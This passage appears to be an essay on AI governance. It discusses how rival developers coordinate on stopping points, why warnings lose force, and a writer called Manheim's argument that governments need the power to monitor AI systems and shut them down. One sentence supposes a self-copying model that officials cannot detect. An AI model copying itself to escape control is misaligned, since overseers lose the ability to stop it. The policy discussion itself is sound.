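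Rivals who have lost a shared stopping place need a new one that is at least as obvious, and each must be able to see the others keeping to it. A signed statement would help them choose it, but they would learn more from watching a competitor stop there when it could have continued.

If people no longer believe a warning, they need fresh evidence of danger, preferably from a different test from the one they have learned to ignore. Repeating that a line was crossed won't persuade someone who has concluded that the crossing was harmless. If people still believe the warning but keep quiet, they need to learn how many others are worried.

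Manheim thinks governments must first be capable of stopping AI, meaning they could monitor the systems and shut them down if they later found it necessary. He does not require them to stop now. He thinks experience has already shown that advance warnings will not work without this capability.

He is clearly right about deterrence by governments. If officials cannot detect a self-copying model or cut off its computing power, their determination makes no difference. Coordination depends less on his condition, because developers can switch off their own training runs without a government's help. The alarm may also have to come before his condition can be met, since governments are unlikely to pay for monitoring and shutdown powers until enough voters are worried.

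The power to shut a model down would also change how voters interpret a government's failure to act. Voters who know their government is powerless can attribute its inaction to that. Once officials can shut a model down but leave it running, many voters will assume that someone checked it and found it safe.
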